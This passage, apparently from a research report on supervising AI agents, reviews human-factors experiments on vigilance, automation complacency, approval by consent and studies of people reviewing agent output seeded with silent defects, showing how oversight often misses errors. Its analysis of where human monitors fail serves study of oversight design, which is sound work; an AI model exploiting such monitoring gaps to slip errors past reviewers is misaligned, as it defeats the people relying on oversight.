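*Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, a more recent experiment with 20 airline pilots, also had mixed results. The pilots flew an engine failure and a gradual build-up of ice, each once by hand and once on autopilot. They noticed the ice slightly sooner when flying by hand, though the difference was only marginally significant. They did not notice the engine failure any sooner. Several pilots were late to notice a problem in manual flight, apparently because they had been correcting for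 it without realising. On autopilot, they most often discovered the ice by seeing the autopilot move the control column, which showed them how much it was correcting to hold the aircraft steady.

### Consent and veto

In these experiments, one party did all the steering. An agent that asks for permission divides the work differently, and Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested a similar arrangement in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Their participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions in a narrow field. Endsley and Kiris varied how much control the participants kept, from manual work to full automation. At one intermediate level, the expert system needed the participant's consent before it acted, which corresponds to step approval. At another, it acted unless the participant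 vetoed its choice. Later, the expert system failed and the participants had to decide for themselves.

Participants with poor situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations for the loss of awareness, including lapses of vigilance, complacency and poorer feedback. They concluded that the shift from active to passive processing of information was the most likely cause. This is the best experimental support for the premise that people fall out of the loop because they stop working through the state of the task.

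A 2014 meta-analysis gives some indication of how much consent helps. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend it against its critics in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). The meta-analysis converts the results of 18 experiments, including Endsley and Kiris's, into ranks. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that a result got worse with every increase in automation, and 0 that there was no consistent trend. For Endsley and Kiris's experiment, the correlation was −0.84 for both situation awareness and performance after the failure. It was 0 for workload, so participants lost awareness without finding the work any easier.

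Awareness declined steadily across the levels of automation, but a rank correlation reflects only the order of the levels, so it can't be used to judge whether people who consent to the automation's actions keep most of the awareness of people who work by hand, or very little of it. The correlation also falls short of −1 because some neighbouring levels did not differ reliably, so we can't safely assume that people stayed more aware when they had to consent than when they could only veto.

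Endsley and Kiris favoured intermediate levels of automation as the best way to preserve awareness and the ability to take over. This suggests that approving steps may prepare the finance officer better than full automation would to finish the comparison himself if the agent breaks down at step 20. Detecting a bad proposal while the agent still seems to be working well is a different ability. A participant who decided quickly after the expert system had visibly failed might still have consented to a wrong route a minute earlier.

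The result also did not replicate cleanly. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber tested a range of intermediate levels on a dynamic control task. More automation went with better situation awareness (rank correlation 0.60) and higher workload (0.80), and it made almost no difference to manual performance after a failure (0.03). The effect of a given level of automation evidently depends a good deal on the task.

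A test with pilots gives more support for leaving the last decision to a person. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets, and the pilot either kept final control over weapon release or left that to the computer too. Pilots who kept control of the release responded faster in their monitoring than pilots under full automation. But releasing a weapon is a grave decision that few people would make absent-mindedly, while permission to combine five sales files is one of dozens of small requests, and the officer has little reason to treat it as important.

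### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic control is closer to the officer's work than steering a cursor is, because controllers mostly read displays and make decisions. Monitoring also became a practical issue there in the 1990s, when proposals known as Free Flight would have made pilots, instead of controllers, responsible for keeping aircraft apart and left controllers to monitor.

In one simulation, 18 controllers handled moderate and heavy traffic under these procedures, sometimes controlling the aircraft and sometimes only monitoring them. They were worse at detecting potential conflicts between aircraft when they only monitored, and also when traffic was heavy. The experimenters recommended that controllers keep the authority to separate aircraft. Unlike the pilots in the landing simulator, the controllers noticed more when they were in control, probably in part because separating aircraft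 requires working out where they will be, which is also how controllers find conflicts. Holding an aircraft on its path does not require a pilot to search for faults. Likewise, the officer is likely to notice the currency mistake by acting at a step only if that step makes him look at the amounts.

In *Implications of reduced involvement in en route air traffic control* (1999), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, controllers worked four 30-minute scenarios. Their measured situation awareness was lower when they monitored, and it fell further as traffic increased. They noticed that their workload was lower but believed that their situation awareness had not changed. Similarly, an officer may sincerely say he has a good grasp of what his agent is doing and still be wrong.

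### The lumberjack effect

Wickens, Onnasch and their colleagues call the general pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees, the harder they fall. More automation improves results and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes people perform worse when it fails.

Their meta-analysis measured this across 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree is higher if the machine takes over later stages of the work, or more of the work within a stage. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, treating statistically insignificant differences as ties. They then averaged the correlations between the two rankings across the experiments.

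| Outcome | Experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after a complete breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit is therefore clearer than the drawback. The averages also hide differences between experiments. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five of the 11 experiments that measured it, did not change in four, and rose in two.

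The most interesting result for step approval comes from six of the experiments, which compared automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that also chooses the action. In these six, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The analysts conclude that people become much more vulnerable to a failure once the machine chooses what to do. They connect this with the generation effect, a finding from memory research that people remember what they produced themselves better than what they only read.

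An agent on the safer side of this boundary would list the columns, totals and currencies of the five sales files and leave the officer to decide how to combine them. Step approval is on the less safe side because an agent that writes the script and then asks for permission has already chosen the action, even though the officer formally decides.

However, the figure of −0.90 is much less reliable than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a breakdown, and members of the meta-analysis team had run both. The idea that choosing keeps people involved is plausible and agrees with Endsley and Kiris's explanation, but there is little evidence for a sharp boundary.

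The meta-analysis also casts doubt on the advice that Endsley and Kiris drew from their experiment. If each increase in automation brings both a benefit and a drawback, no middle level gives designers the benefit without the drawback. Where a return to manual work is a serious concern, the analysts advise designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions, though they accept that routine results will be somewhat worse.

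### The dispute over nuclear plant operators

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and one of the few that used professional air traffic controllers found no effect on any outcome. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the pattern would hold for experts in complex workplaces, and tested it with professional operators in a full simulator of a nuclear plant control room (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020).

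The operators ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation handled it no worse than crews with less, and they scored higher on the study's measure of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

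Jamieson and Skraaning had been sceptical before they had these data. In an earlier exchange, they argued that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable, so researchers should build up design principles from studies of real work rather than deduce them from laboratory results.

Wickens and colleagues raise five objections in their reply. The most important is that the failure was in a plant valve, while the procedure system that helped the crews worked throughout. Good automation might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, but the lumberjack effect is about what happens when the automation itself breaks down or gives bad advice.

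The objection is right, and it matters for agents. In an equivalent of the nuclear test, the agent would work perfectly while one of the branches sent it a damaged file, whereas in the branch case the agent itself makes the mistake. But the meta-analysis does not quite cover the officer's problem either, because its measure of performance after failure concerns complete breakdowns, after which people know they have to take over, while at step 4 the agent carries on as if nothing were wrong.

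Wickens and colleagues also criticise the measure of situation awareness. The crews had to judge which plant readings were important in a given situation, which someone with good general knowledge of the plant could do without knowing the current readings. Likewise, the officer may know that currencies matter when comparing branches but not know that one of these five files is in pounds.

The study also had only eight crews in each order of conditions, which may be too few to detect a real difference. It did not measure performance in routine operation, so it could not have found a trade-off between routine performance and performance after a failure.

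Wickens and colleagues' remaining objection is that Jamieson and Skraaning should have given more weight to the operators' reports of feeling more out of the loop with more automation. This objection is weaker, because such reports can be wrong. In the Federal Aviation Administration's study, air traffic controllers felt no loss of awareness when their measured awareness fell. The operators' ratings are therefore poor evidence for either side.

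Wickens and colleagues concede the main point, that the earlier research included few experts doing realistic work. They regard the effect in such settings as an open question. This is fair, because the nuclear study gives no good reason to think that experts are unaffected.

Later work has not settled the matter. In 2024 Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a taxonomy of what counts as an automation failure, based on commercial aviation accidents. One commentator welcomed it but found that its definitions overlapped, and recommended Bayesian statistics for judging how strongly findings like the nuclear result support the absence of an effect. Research on partially automated cars is also divided. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies found a poorer level of mental workload with the automation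 on, while others found it about the same as in manual driving.

### From tracking tasks to agent runs

In the tracking experiments, much of the advantage of being in control was reacting seconds sooner. Reacting quickly has almost no value when an agent waits for its user, unless the agent is about to delete the files. The students who steered could also feel through their hands that the system had changed, whereas an agent's user gets no physical signal of an error such as a missing currency conversion.

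The monitors in those experiments expected failures, which made their job easier than the officer's. Each of Wickens and Kessel's trials lasted two and a half minutes and contained four to six failures, so a student encountered one roughly every half minute and knew his task was to find it. An officer who has seen thirty good runs doesn't expect a failure. Monitors of an agent might therefore do considerably worse than these students, and the gap between doing a task and watching it might be wider than the experiments found.

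Most of the people in control also did the whole task, or at least one whole axis of it, but someone who intervenes in an agent's work may act on only one step in forty. The participants in Endsley and Kiris's experiment who gave consent to an expert system's actions were closer to the way people use agents, but the system's failure was meant to test their ability to take over. The people who monitored did so live, and no group received a complete record afterwards to study for as long as they liked, so these experiments cannot show that acting during a run is better than reviewing it afterwards.

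Manual practice improved later monitoring, and people seem to lose awareness when they stop processing information actively. These two results depend least on speed. Both are consistent with having the officer make some choices himself, such as deciding how to combine the files before he sees the agent's script. They offer less support for asking him to approve a choice the agent has already made.

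Kessel and Wickens's students began monitoring right after three days of steering, so their manual skill had little time to fade. An officer, however, may go on using an agent for years after he last built a branch comparison himself.

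## Experiments on vigilance, complacency and approval by consent

Two older lines of research bear on whether the finance officer would stay attentive after thirty good runs if the agent kept asking for his approval. Psychologists have measured how well people notice rare events, and aviation researchers have tested pilots who had to approve an automatic system's actions before it carried them out.

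### Looking for something rare

Norman Mackworth wanted to know why radar operators on wartime air patrols missed submarines late in their watch. He sat people in front of a blank clock face on which a pointer moved one step every second. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps, and the participant had to press a key. In a two-hour session, participants missed about 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and roughly a quarter in each later one. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement, and have since found it in people who watch for computer intrusions, run semi-automated trains and control industrial processes.

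Mackworth's participants still caught most of the double jumps at the end, so their performance declined less than the half-hour limit that Bainbridge drew from his work implies. But the jumps came every two and a half minutes on average, while a good automatic system may run for weeks without a fault.

The vigilance decrement matters most for live monitoring. If the officer looks away while step 4 scrolls past, he misses it, just as Mackworth's participants missed double jumps. Step approval breaks up the watching and keeps the script on the screen until he answers.

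Even an officer who sets his own pace is subject to the prevalence effect, which means that people miss a target more often when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for a tool among overlapping objects, in pictures a little like luggage X-rays. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7 percent of the tools. When only one picture in a hundred contained one, they missed 30 percent. Nobody was hurrying them, but they gave up looking sooner because they had seen so many pictures without a tool.

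The officer has much the same task when he gets an approval request, since he has to look at a script and say whether anything is wrong with it. If one script in a hundred has a fault, he is searching under the same conditions as the people who missed 30 percent of the tools. He may well do worse, because the fault at step 4 is a line the agent left out, which is harder to notice than a tool in plain view.

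### Complacency

Mackworth's and Wolfe's participants did their own searching, but the officer has a machine that is normally right, which gives him a further reason to look less carefully. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants, usually after it has been reliable for some time. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they describe as the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance.

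Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) describe an experiment of this kind in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a report for the US Navy. Twenty-four adults worked on a simple flight simulation with three tasks. They kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks by hand, while a computer monitored four meters for them. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a meter's pointer drifted out of its normal range. Usually the computer detected this, lit a red light and corrected the fault. When it didn't, a green light labelled "OK" stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the drifting pointer and press a key.

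For half the participants, the computer's reliability stayed the same throughout, at either 14 or 9 of the 16 malfunctions caught in each ten-minute block. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels from one block to the next. All the participants knew that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed, but the experimenters also told them to focus on the two manual tasks.

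The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every block after that. Participants whose computer varied in reliability were soon catching more than 80 percent of the malfunctions it missed, while the others continued to catch few. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched off the computer's monitoring. The participants who had worked with constant reliability then improved but never caught up.

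Parasuraman and his co-authors explain this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". People form a view of a device when they first encounter it, and that view becomes harder to change if the device keeps behaving the same way. They have no chance to settle on a view of a computer whose behavior changes every ten minutes.

Complacency is a fair description of how the participants with the constant computer monitored the meters, although they may have decided that the meters deserved only an occasional glance because they had been told to concentrate on their other two tasks. The participants with the variable computer caught far more malfunctions and did just as well at tracking and fuel management, so the others could evidently have checked more without visibly harming their other work.

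Most surprisingly, the level of reliability made no difference as long as it was constant. Participants whose computer missed seven malfunctions in every ten minutes were no better at catching them than those whose computer missed two. So people don't necessarily check a machine better when it fails more often.

The 1993 article reports two experiments with a total of 40 participants. They detected failures very efficiently when watching the meters was their only task, whether or not the computer's reliability varied, and did poorly only when other work competed for their attention. An officer who gives the agent's requests his whole attention may therefore check them well, at least for a while. But he bought the agent so that he could do other work, and he answers its requests between emails. His agent also fails far less often than the computer in these experiments.

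### Management by consent

Aviation has a close precedent for step approval, called management by consent, in which an automatic system cannot act until the pilot explicitly agrees. Under management by exception, the system can start an action without the pilot's agreement.

In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred management by consent, in which the automation asks before acting, and most often gave control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, the workload was high or the task was not critical. This suggests that many people will like the idea of an agent asking for approval but find the requests a nuisance, since most requests are routine and most users are busy. Of the pilots surveyed, 78.2 percent had at some time been surprised by what their automation did.

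Pilots' opinions of consent don't show whether it works. Endsley and Kiris's consent condition tested how well people took over after the automation had visibly failed. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, came closer to the officer's problem by testing whether people notice a bad proposal while everything still seems to be working.

Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descent scenarios while responding to a series of clearances, which are air traffic control's instructions on where and how high to fly. Each scenario contained a different conflict that the pilot should have noticed before letting the automation go ahead.

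*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999), an earlier conference paper, explains the two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong. It may break a regulation, for example, or call for a descent to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is fine, but the automation does too much or too little in carrying it out, in a way the pilot does not expect or want.

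The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They did particularly badly with implementation conflicts, which they were most likely to miss when the automation did more than they expected.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001), a review written for the US Air Force, gives an example of automation that does too much. When a pilot enters a different landing runway, some flight management computers delete all the altitude restrictions for the descent. The designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing in the opposite direction, and so needs a new descent profile. But if the controller has only moved the aircraft to a parallel runway, the old restrictions still apply, and the pilot may break one without knowing that it is gone. Pilots often do not check for the deletion because they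 do not expect it.

The mistake at step 4 is also an implementation conflict. The officer wants the agent to combine the five files, and the script does, but it leaves out the conversion. An agent can also do too much, for instance by deleting rows that look like duplicates while combining the files. The officer would check that all five branches are there and approve the script, which would then reduce two genuine sales of the same amount on the same day to one. If he is like the pilots, he is even less likely to notice the deletion than the missing conversion.

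Olson and Sarter attribute the missed conflicts to the automation's poor feedback about what it was going to do and to the pilots' trouble forming expectations of its behaviour. Olson adds that pilots in highly automated cockpits look at particular indications to confirm that the system is doing what they expect, and no longer do a general scan of all their instruments. They can therefore easily miss anything else the system does.

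Better access to information does not fully solve this. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the computer page that would have revealed an error still overlooked it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. An officer who conscientiously opens the script at step 4 may also overlook an error in it.

These results support asking the officer what he expects before he sees the agent's proposal, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Mitchell and colleagues also point to anchoring, people's tendency to agree more readily with an AI system's decision when they see it before reaching their own. An officer who has written "convert to euros, then add up" can compare the script with his own plan. If he sees the script first, he will probably check only that it looks like a script for combining files.

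In *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, a dissertation on the same problem, Olson (1999) found that both high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation contributed to missed conflicts. Too much trust therefore does not explain everything the pilots missed, since a pilot can evidently be wary of a system and still not know what to look for.

Entering an instruction by hand may also have been a useful check, since a pilot who has to dial in a new altitude is more likely to remember the current one. In a 1999 simulator study that Olson describes, one system loaded clearances into the aircraft's computers automatically. Pilots who used it knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft began to climb, they responded late or tried to troubleshoot an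 autopilot that was working correctly.

Step intervention also requires correcting a problem after noticing it. Olson cites a study of pilots in which more than 75 percent of the reported problems with overriding automation involved reprogramming it, and the rest involved taking manual control. The officer may likewise find it easier to convert the British file himself than to explain to the agent what it should have done.

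All the pilots in the experiment worked under management by consent, so it cannot show whether they would have missed more conflicts with only a veto, or fewer if they had reviewed the flight afterwards. Time pressure worsened their performance, and an agent that waits for approval doesn't put its user under time pressure, though the user's other work may. However, every scenario contained a conflict, and pilots meet conflicts much less often on ordinary flights. If the prevalence effect applies here, consent would work less well on an ordinary flight than it did in the experiment.

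### Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel

Makers of partly automated cars have tried to keep drivers involved by requiring them to look at the road and hold the steering wheel. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested how well this works in three experiments with 106 drivers, all Volvo Cars employees (*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 2018).

In the first experiment, which had no such requirements, thirty drivers sat behind the wheel of a car that drove itself round a test track for half an hour, following another car. The experimenters asked them to supervise it but gave them few details. More than a third looked away from the road for over eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the test car braked for an obstacle.

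In the other two experiments, 76 drivers received reminders when they looked away for too long. Sixteen had read a short manual on the car's limitations and the driver's responsibilities. The other 60 had taken a half-hour class, which explained that the car would not detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake or steer. After 30 minutes of almost faultless driving, the car in front swerved and revealed either a garbage bag or an inflatable car about three seconds ahead. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

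Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the object, even though the reminders had kept them looking where they should. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not help either. Nine of the 30 who had to keep their hands on it crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who had taken the same class and were free to let go.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used videos of these 76 drivers to see when each reacted. All but one kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds before reaching the object. Drivers who had to hold the wheel typically began to steer 1.3 seconds before reaching it, and those who did not have to began 1.6 seconds before, but the difference was not statistically significant. About half of the drivers who crashed never steered.

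Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 who reported low trust did. Nearly all of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, although the experimenters had told them otherwise. The car's half hour of good driving had apparently influenced them more than the instructions. Seeing the car make a mistake did not necessarily correct this expectation. The 16 drivers in the second experiment had already seen the car drift into the next lane after 15 minutes, and five of them still hit the bag.

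Most drivers avoided the object without trouble. The drivers rated their trust after the event, so the crash may have influenced their answers. They also knew they were on a test track with a safety driver in the back, and two of the five who hit the bag said they had deliberately left it to the car. The experiments therefore cannot be used to estimate how often people would crash on a public road. They do show that a person can meet every visible requirement of involvement and still leave the decision to the machine.

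Holding a wheel that turns by itself is much like clicking "approve", because the driver's hands are in place but don't have to do anything. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* is a simulator study of cars that steer and control their own speed under the driver's supervision. Drivers in these cars responded to hazards later, and with less time left before a collision, than when they drove manually. Most of those driving manually acted before the hazard had fully developed.

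The officer has much longer than three seconds to correct a wrong expectation, but he needs a reason to use that time. If he assumes that the agent routinely deals with currencies, he can look straight at the script and approve it, as the drivers looked straight at the bag.

### Handing the task back

If token involvement does little, a system could return the real task to the person from time to time. Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), with a flight simulation like the one described above. Participants completed three half-hour sessions in which a computer watched the engine gauges for them. In the middle of the second session, one group had to watch the gauges themselves for ten minutes before the computer took over again. A second group had to do so only if they had been monitoring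 poorly. For a third group, the computer watched the gauges throughout.

During the first 40 minutes, all the groups caught few of the computer's failures. The two groups that then did ten minutes of manual work caught significantly more afterwards. This fits Kessel and Wickens's finding that people who had steered first were better at monitoring later, and it supports Bainbridge's suggestion of a short period of manual control in each shift.

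It is less clear why the manual work helped. It may have refreshed the participants' skill at reading the gauges, or it may have reminded them how often the gauges go wrong, because for ten minutes they had to find every malfunction themselves. If the second explanation is right, the officer could get much of the benefit from a list of the mistakes his agent has made. The sessions were short, so the experiment does not show how long the improvement lasts or how often a daily user of an agent would need to repeat the exercise.

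People may do a task badly when it is handed back to them after a period of leaving it to a machine. In an experiment in the Navy report by Parasuraman and colleagues, 18 young adults had one of their three tasks automated for ten minutes at a time, between ten-minute periods of manual work. Their manual performance did not suffer when they got the task back. But ten minutes is a very short absence, so the result doesn't show how well an officer would combine sales files after two years of not doing it.

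The remedy would work on the branch comparison only if the officer got back the right part of the job. Drawing a chart by hand would just give him practice with charts, whereas he would see the British amounts if he combined last year's files himself once a quarter.

### Planting errors

Airports use a different remedy for the rarity of weapons in luggage. Software inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether he found it. The screener therefore sees many more weapons than passengers carry, and his employer gets a record of how many he catches. Experiments that Wolfe and his colleagues published in 2007 give this approach some support. Short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare targets afterwards.

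Bainbridge rejected a similar proposal for process plants. People often suggested raising the signal rate artificially to overcome vigilance problems, but she thought it would be a mistake to do this by making the computer fail more often, because the operator would then stop trusting it.

Her warning applies to agents but not to luggage screening. A planted gun does not make the X-ray machine look unreliable, because the machine is not responsible for what is in the bag, whereas a planted mistake looks like the agent's own. If the software adds a wrong total at step 12 and the officer finds it, he will naturally think less of the agent. The software could tell him at once that the error was planted, as the airport software does, and in theory he could then judge the agent only on its real mistakes. An experiment would have to test whether people can disregard the planted ones.

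Reducing an officer's excessive trust in his agent does not automatically make him check it better. In Olson's dissertation, low trust in the automation was associated with missed conflicts, and in the Navy experiment, people whose computer failed more often caught no larger a share of its failures. The Navy participants never learned what they had missed, because the pointer returned to normal after ten seconds. Telling people about their misses may be the most useful part of the airport method, and an employer could do some of this with an agent's real mistakes, once somebody has found them.

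Planted errors also teach people to look for the kinds of error that were planted. If the officer keeps finding missing rows, he will check for missing rows. To prepare him for step 4, someone at the company would have to think of mixed currencies, and could then have the software check every file for them instead. Bainbridge similarly argued that a computer that can generate the correct values for an operator to compare against should be able to do the monitoring too. Planting is more useful for errors that software can produce but cannot reliably recognise in real work, such as a plausible but wrong reason for leaving a branch out of the averages. The software must also track every error it plants and undo the ones the officer misses, or they will end up in the memo.

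## Experiments on reviewing finished agent work

Researchers have also planted errors in the work of AI agents to measure how many of the errors people catch. If people caught most of them, the finance officer could safely read just the finished memo and would have little reason to watch the run.

### Code that passes its checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave each of 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent to do them with. In each task, the agent wrote one function directly into the participant's file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They also had to run automatic checks, whose contents they could not see, and could hand the code in only once it passed. The experimenters told them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

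Each participant received correct code in two of the tasks. In two others, the code failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. For example, one task was to total each member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds.

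People readily recognised the visible failures, but they found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39 percent). The rate varied widely between tasks. Nine of 12 participants fixed the missing refunds, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped. With other defects, the average could easily have been much higher or lower.

Participants had little idea when they had left a defect unfixed. For 79 percent of the silent defects they left in the code, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident in these cases as when they had fixed the defect.

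Participants worked at their own pace, which is a major advantage for a reviewer, but they mostly didn't use the time available. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they left the defect in and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, but participants who fixed a defect also spent a larger share of the task without typing (62 percent, compared with 43 percent), which is consistent with reading and thinking.

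Ratings of thoroughness were more informative than ratings of confidence. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and left the other, and on average they rated their checking as more thorough on the task where they succeeded, by almost one point out of five. An employer who wants to know whether the officer has reviewed a memo might learn more by asking how thoroughly he checked it compared with his usual practice than by asking whether he is sure of it.

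More skilled programmers fixed more of their silent defects. The six beginners fixed 17 percent, the 23 intermediate programmers 39 percent and the seven advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience delegating work to AI agents made no detectable difference.

A visible failure seems to have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. If the effect is real, one good result was enough to make people less careful again. However, the group with the intervening task had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

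Participants also did better after the experimenters showed them, halfway through, the true results of their first three tasks. They fixed 28 percent of the silent defects before this and 51 percent afterwards, though their confidence hardly changed. This weakly supports the idea that telling people about their misses is the useful part of planting errors. Everyone received the feedback, so practice alone may explain the improvement.

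The experiment was easier than the officer's job in one respect, because the agent's code was wrong in two-thirds of the tasks. But nothing depended on the code, and one participant admitted that they would have checked more if the task had been serious.

### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and her co-authors traced what participants did about each silent defect. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one. They failed to fix 43 defects, which break down as follows.

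| How far the participant got | Defects left in the code |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Added only generic checks | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

A generic check is one a person could do on any task, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In the billing task, these checks might not have exposed the missing refunds. A test with a cancelled charge might not have either, although cancellations were part of the task. A participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether the balance came to zero, or notice the fault by reading the code.

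In 34 of the 43 cases, participants never had the decisive evidence in front of them. An employer who counted clicks or test runs could easily have mistaken their activity for oversight. After the feedback, participants recognised 54 percent of the defects instead of 31 percent. They added checks of their own just as often as before, so the improvement did not come from more frequent checking.

The officer could fail at any of the same points. He could add up the columns in the memo again, which would not reveal a currency error. He could look for duplicate sales and find none. He might do the right check, comparing the British total with the branch's own accounts, and misread the result. The agent treated pounds as euros without changing the numbers, so the two totals would differ only in the currency sign, and an officer in a hurry could take the matching digits for confirmation.

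### Errors in a web agent's answers

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied longer agent runs, which take more work to review than a single Python function. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent browses the web, runs code and handles files. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

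In the first study, people used the agent live. They could edit its plan before it started (plan approval) and take over the browser at any time (step intervention), and the agent had to ask their approval for irreversible actions (step approval). The experimenters gave them three tasks to run simultaneously to encourage multitasking.

Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the person and agent together got 1 of 9 pizza orders wrong, 5 of 10 collections of tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 answers to a question about how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

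In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, although residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI raised the question and the other because they glanced at the screen at the right moment.

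The controls did little to help with errors that people did not notice. Estimating a ticket price is not irreversible, so the agent did not have to ask about it. Some participants noticed something odd but did not act on it. One saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website, which seemed to defeat the purpose, but decided to trust it anyway.

Participants also found the controls too crude. When the agent called them back for approval, several wanted to suggest an alternative instead of just accepting or refusing. Four wanted to return to a faulty step, change it and let the agent continue from there, as Sabouri and colleagues' spreadsheet agent allows. The study is weak evidence against live controls in general, because the participants were new to the system and had three tasks to watch, and nobody worked without the controls for comparison.

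In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues removed the live controls and asked people to judge finished runs. To test whether a shorter account of the trace would help, they made three kinds of summary by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation summary explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, checked off what the agent had done, and stated the agent's assumptions. Participants could always see the full trace as well.

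| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | All answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with its own three tasks, so some of the difference may be due to the tasks. Participants' explanations of their mistakes are more revealing. When they accepted a wrong answer, they most often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart of the branch comparison would show the agent combining the files, working out sales per square metre, drawing the charts and writing the memo. The officer would have done the same, and he wouldn't be able to tell from the flowchart that one of these sensible steps had gone wrong.

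The third study compared an improved specification, linked to the relevant places in the trace, with the ordinary Magentic-UI trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each interface, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new interface and 271 seconds with the old one. Their overall accuracy rose only from 73 to 77 percent, or two more correct judgements out of 48.

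The published averages imply that the new interface did not help participants catch more errors. They apparently accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and the gain came from accepting two correct answers that they had rejected with the old one. But they were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old. With 12 participants, all these estimates are very uncertain, and the range for the effect on confidence only just excludes zero.

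The green ticks may have been partly responsible. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the trace recorded it as met, even if the record was wrong, because an automatic system working from the trace would probably do the same. If the officer's agent recorded that all amounts were in euros, he would see a tick beside "same currency". Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Few people would have time for such a thorough review in their daily work.

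### Choices buried in a long run

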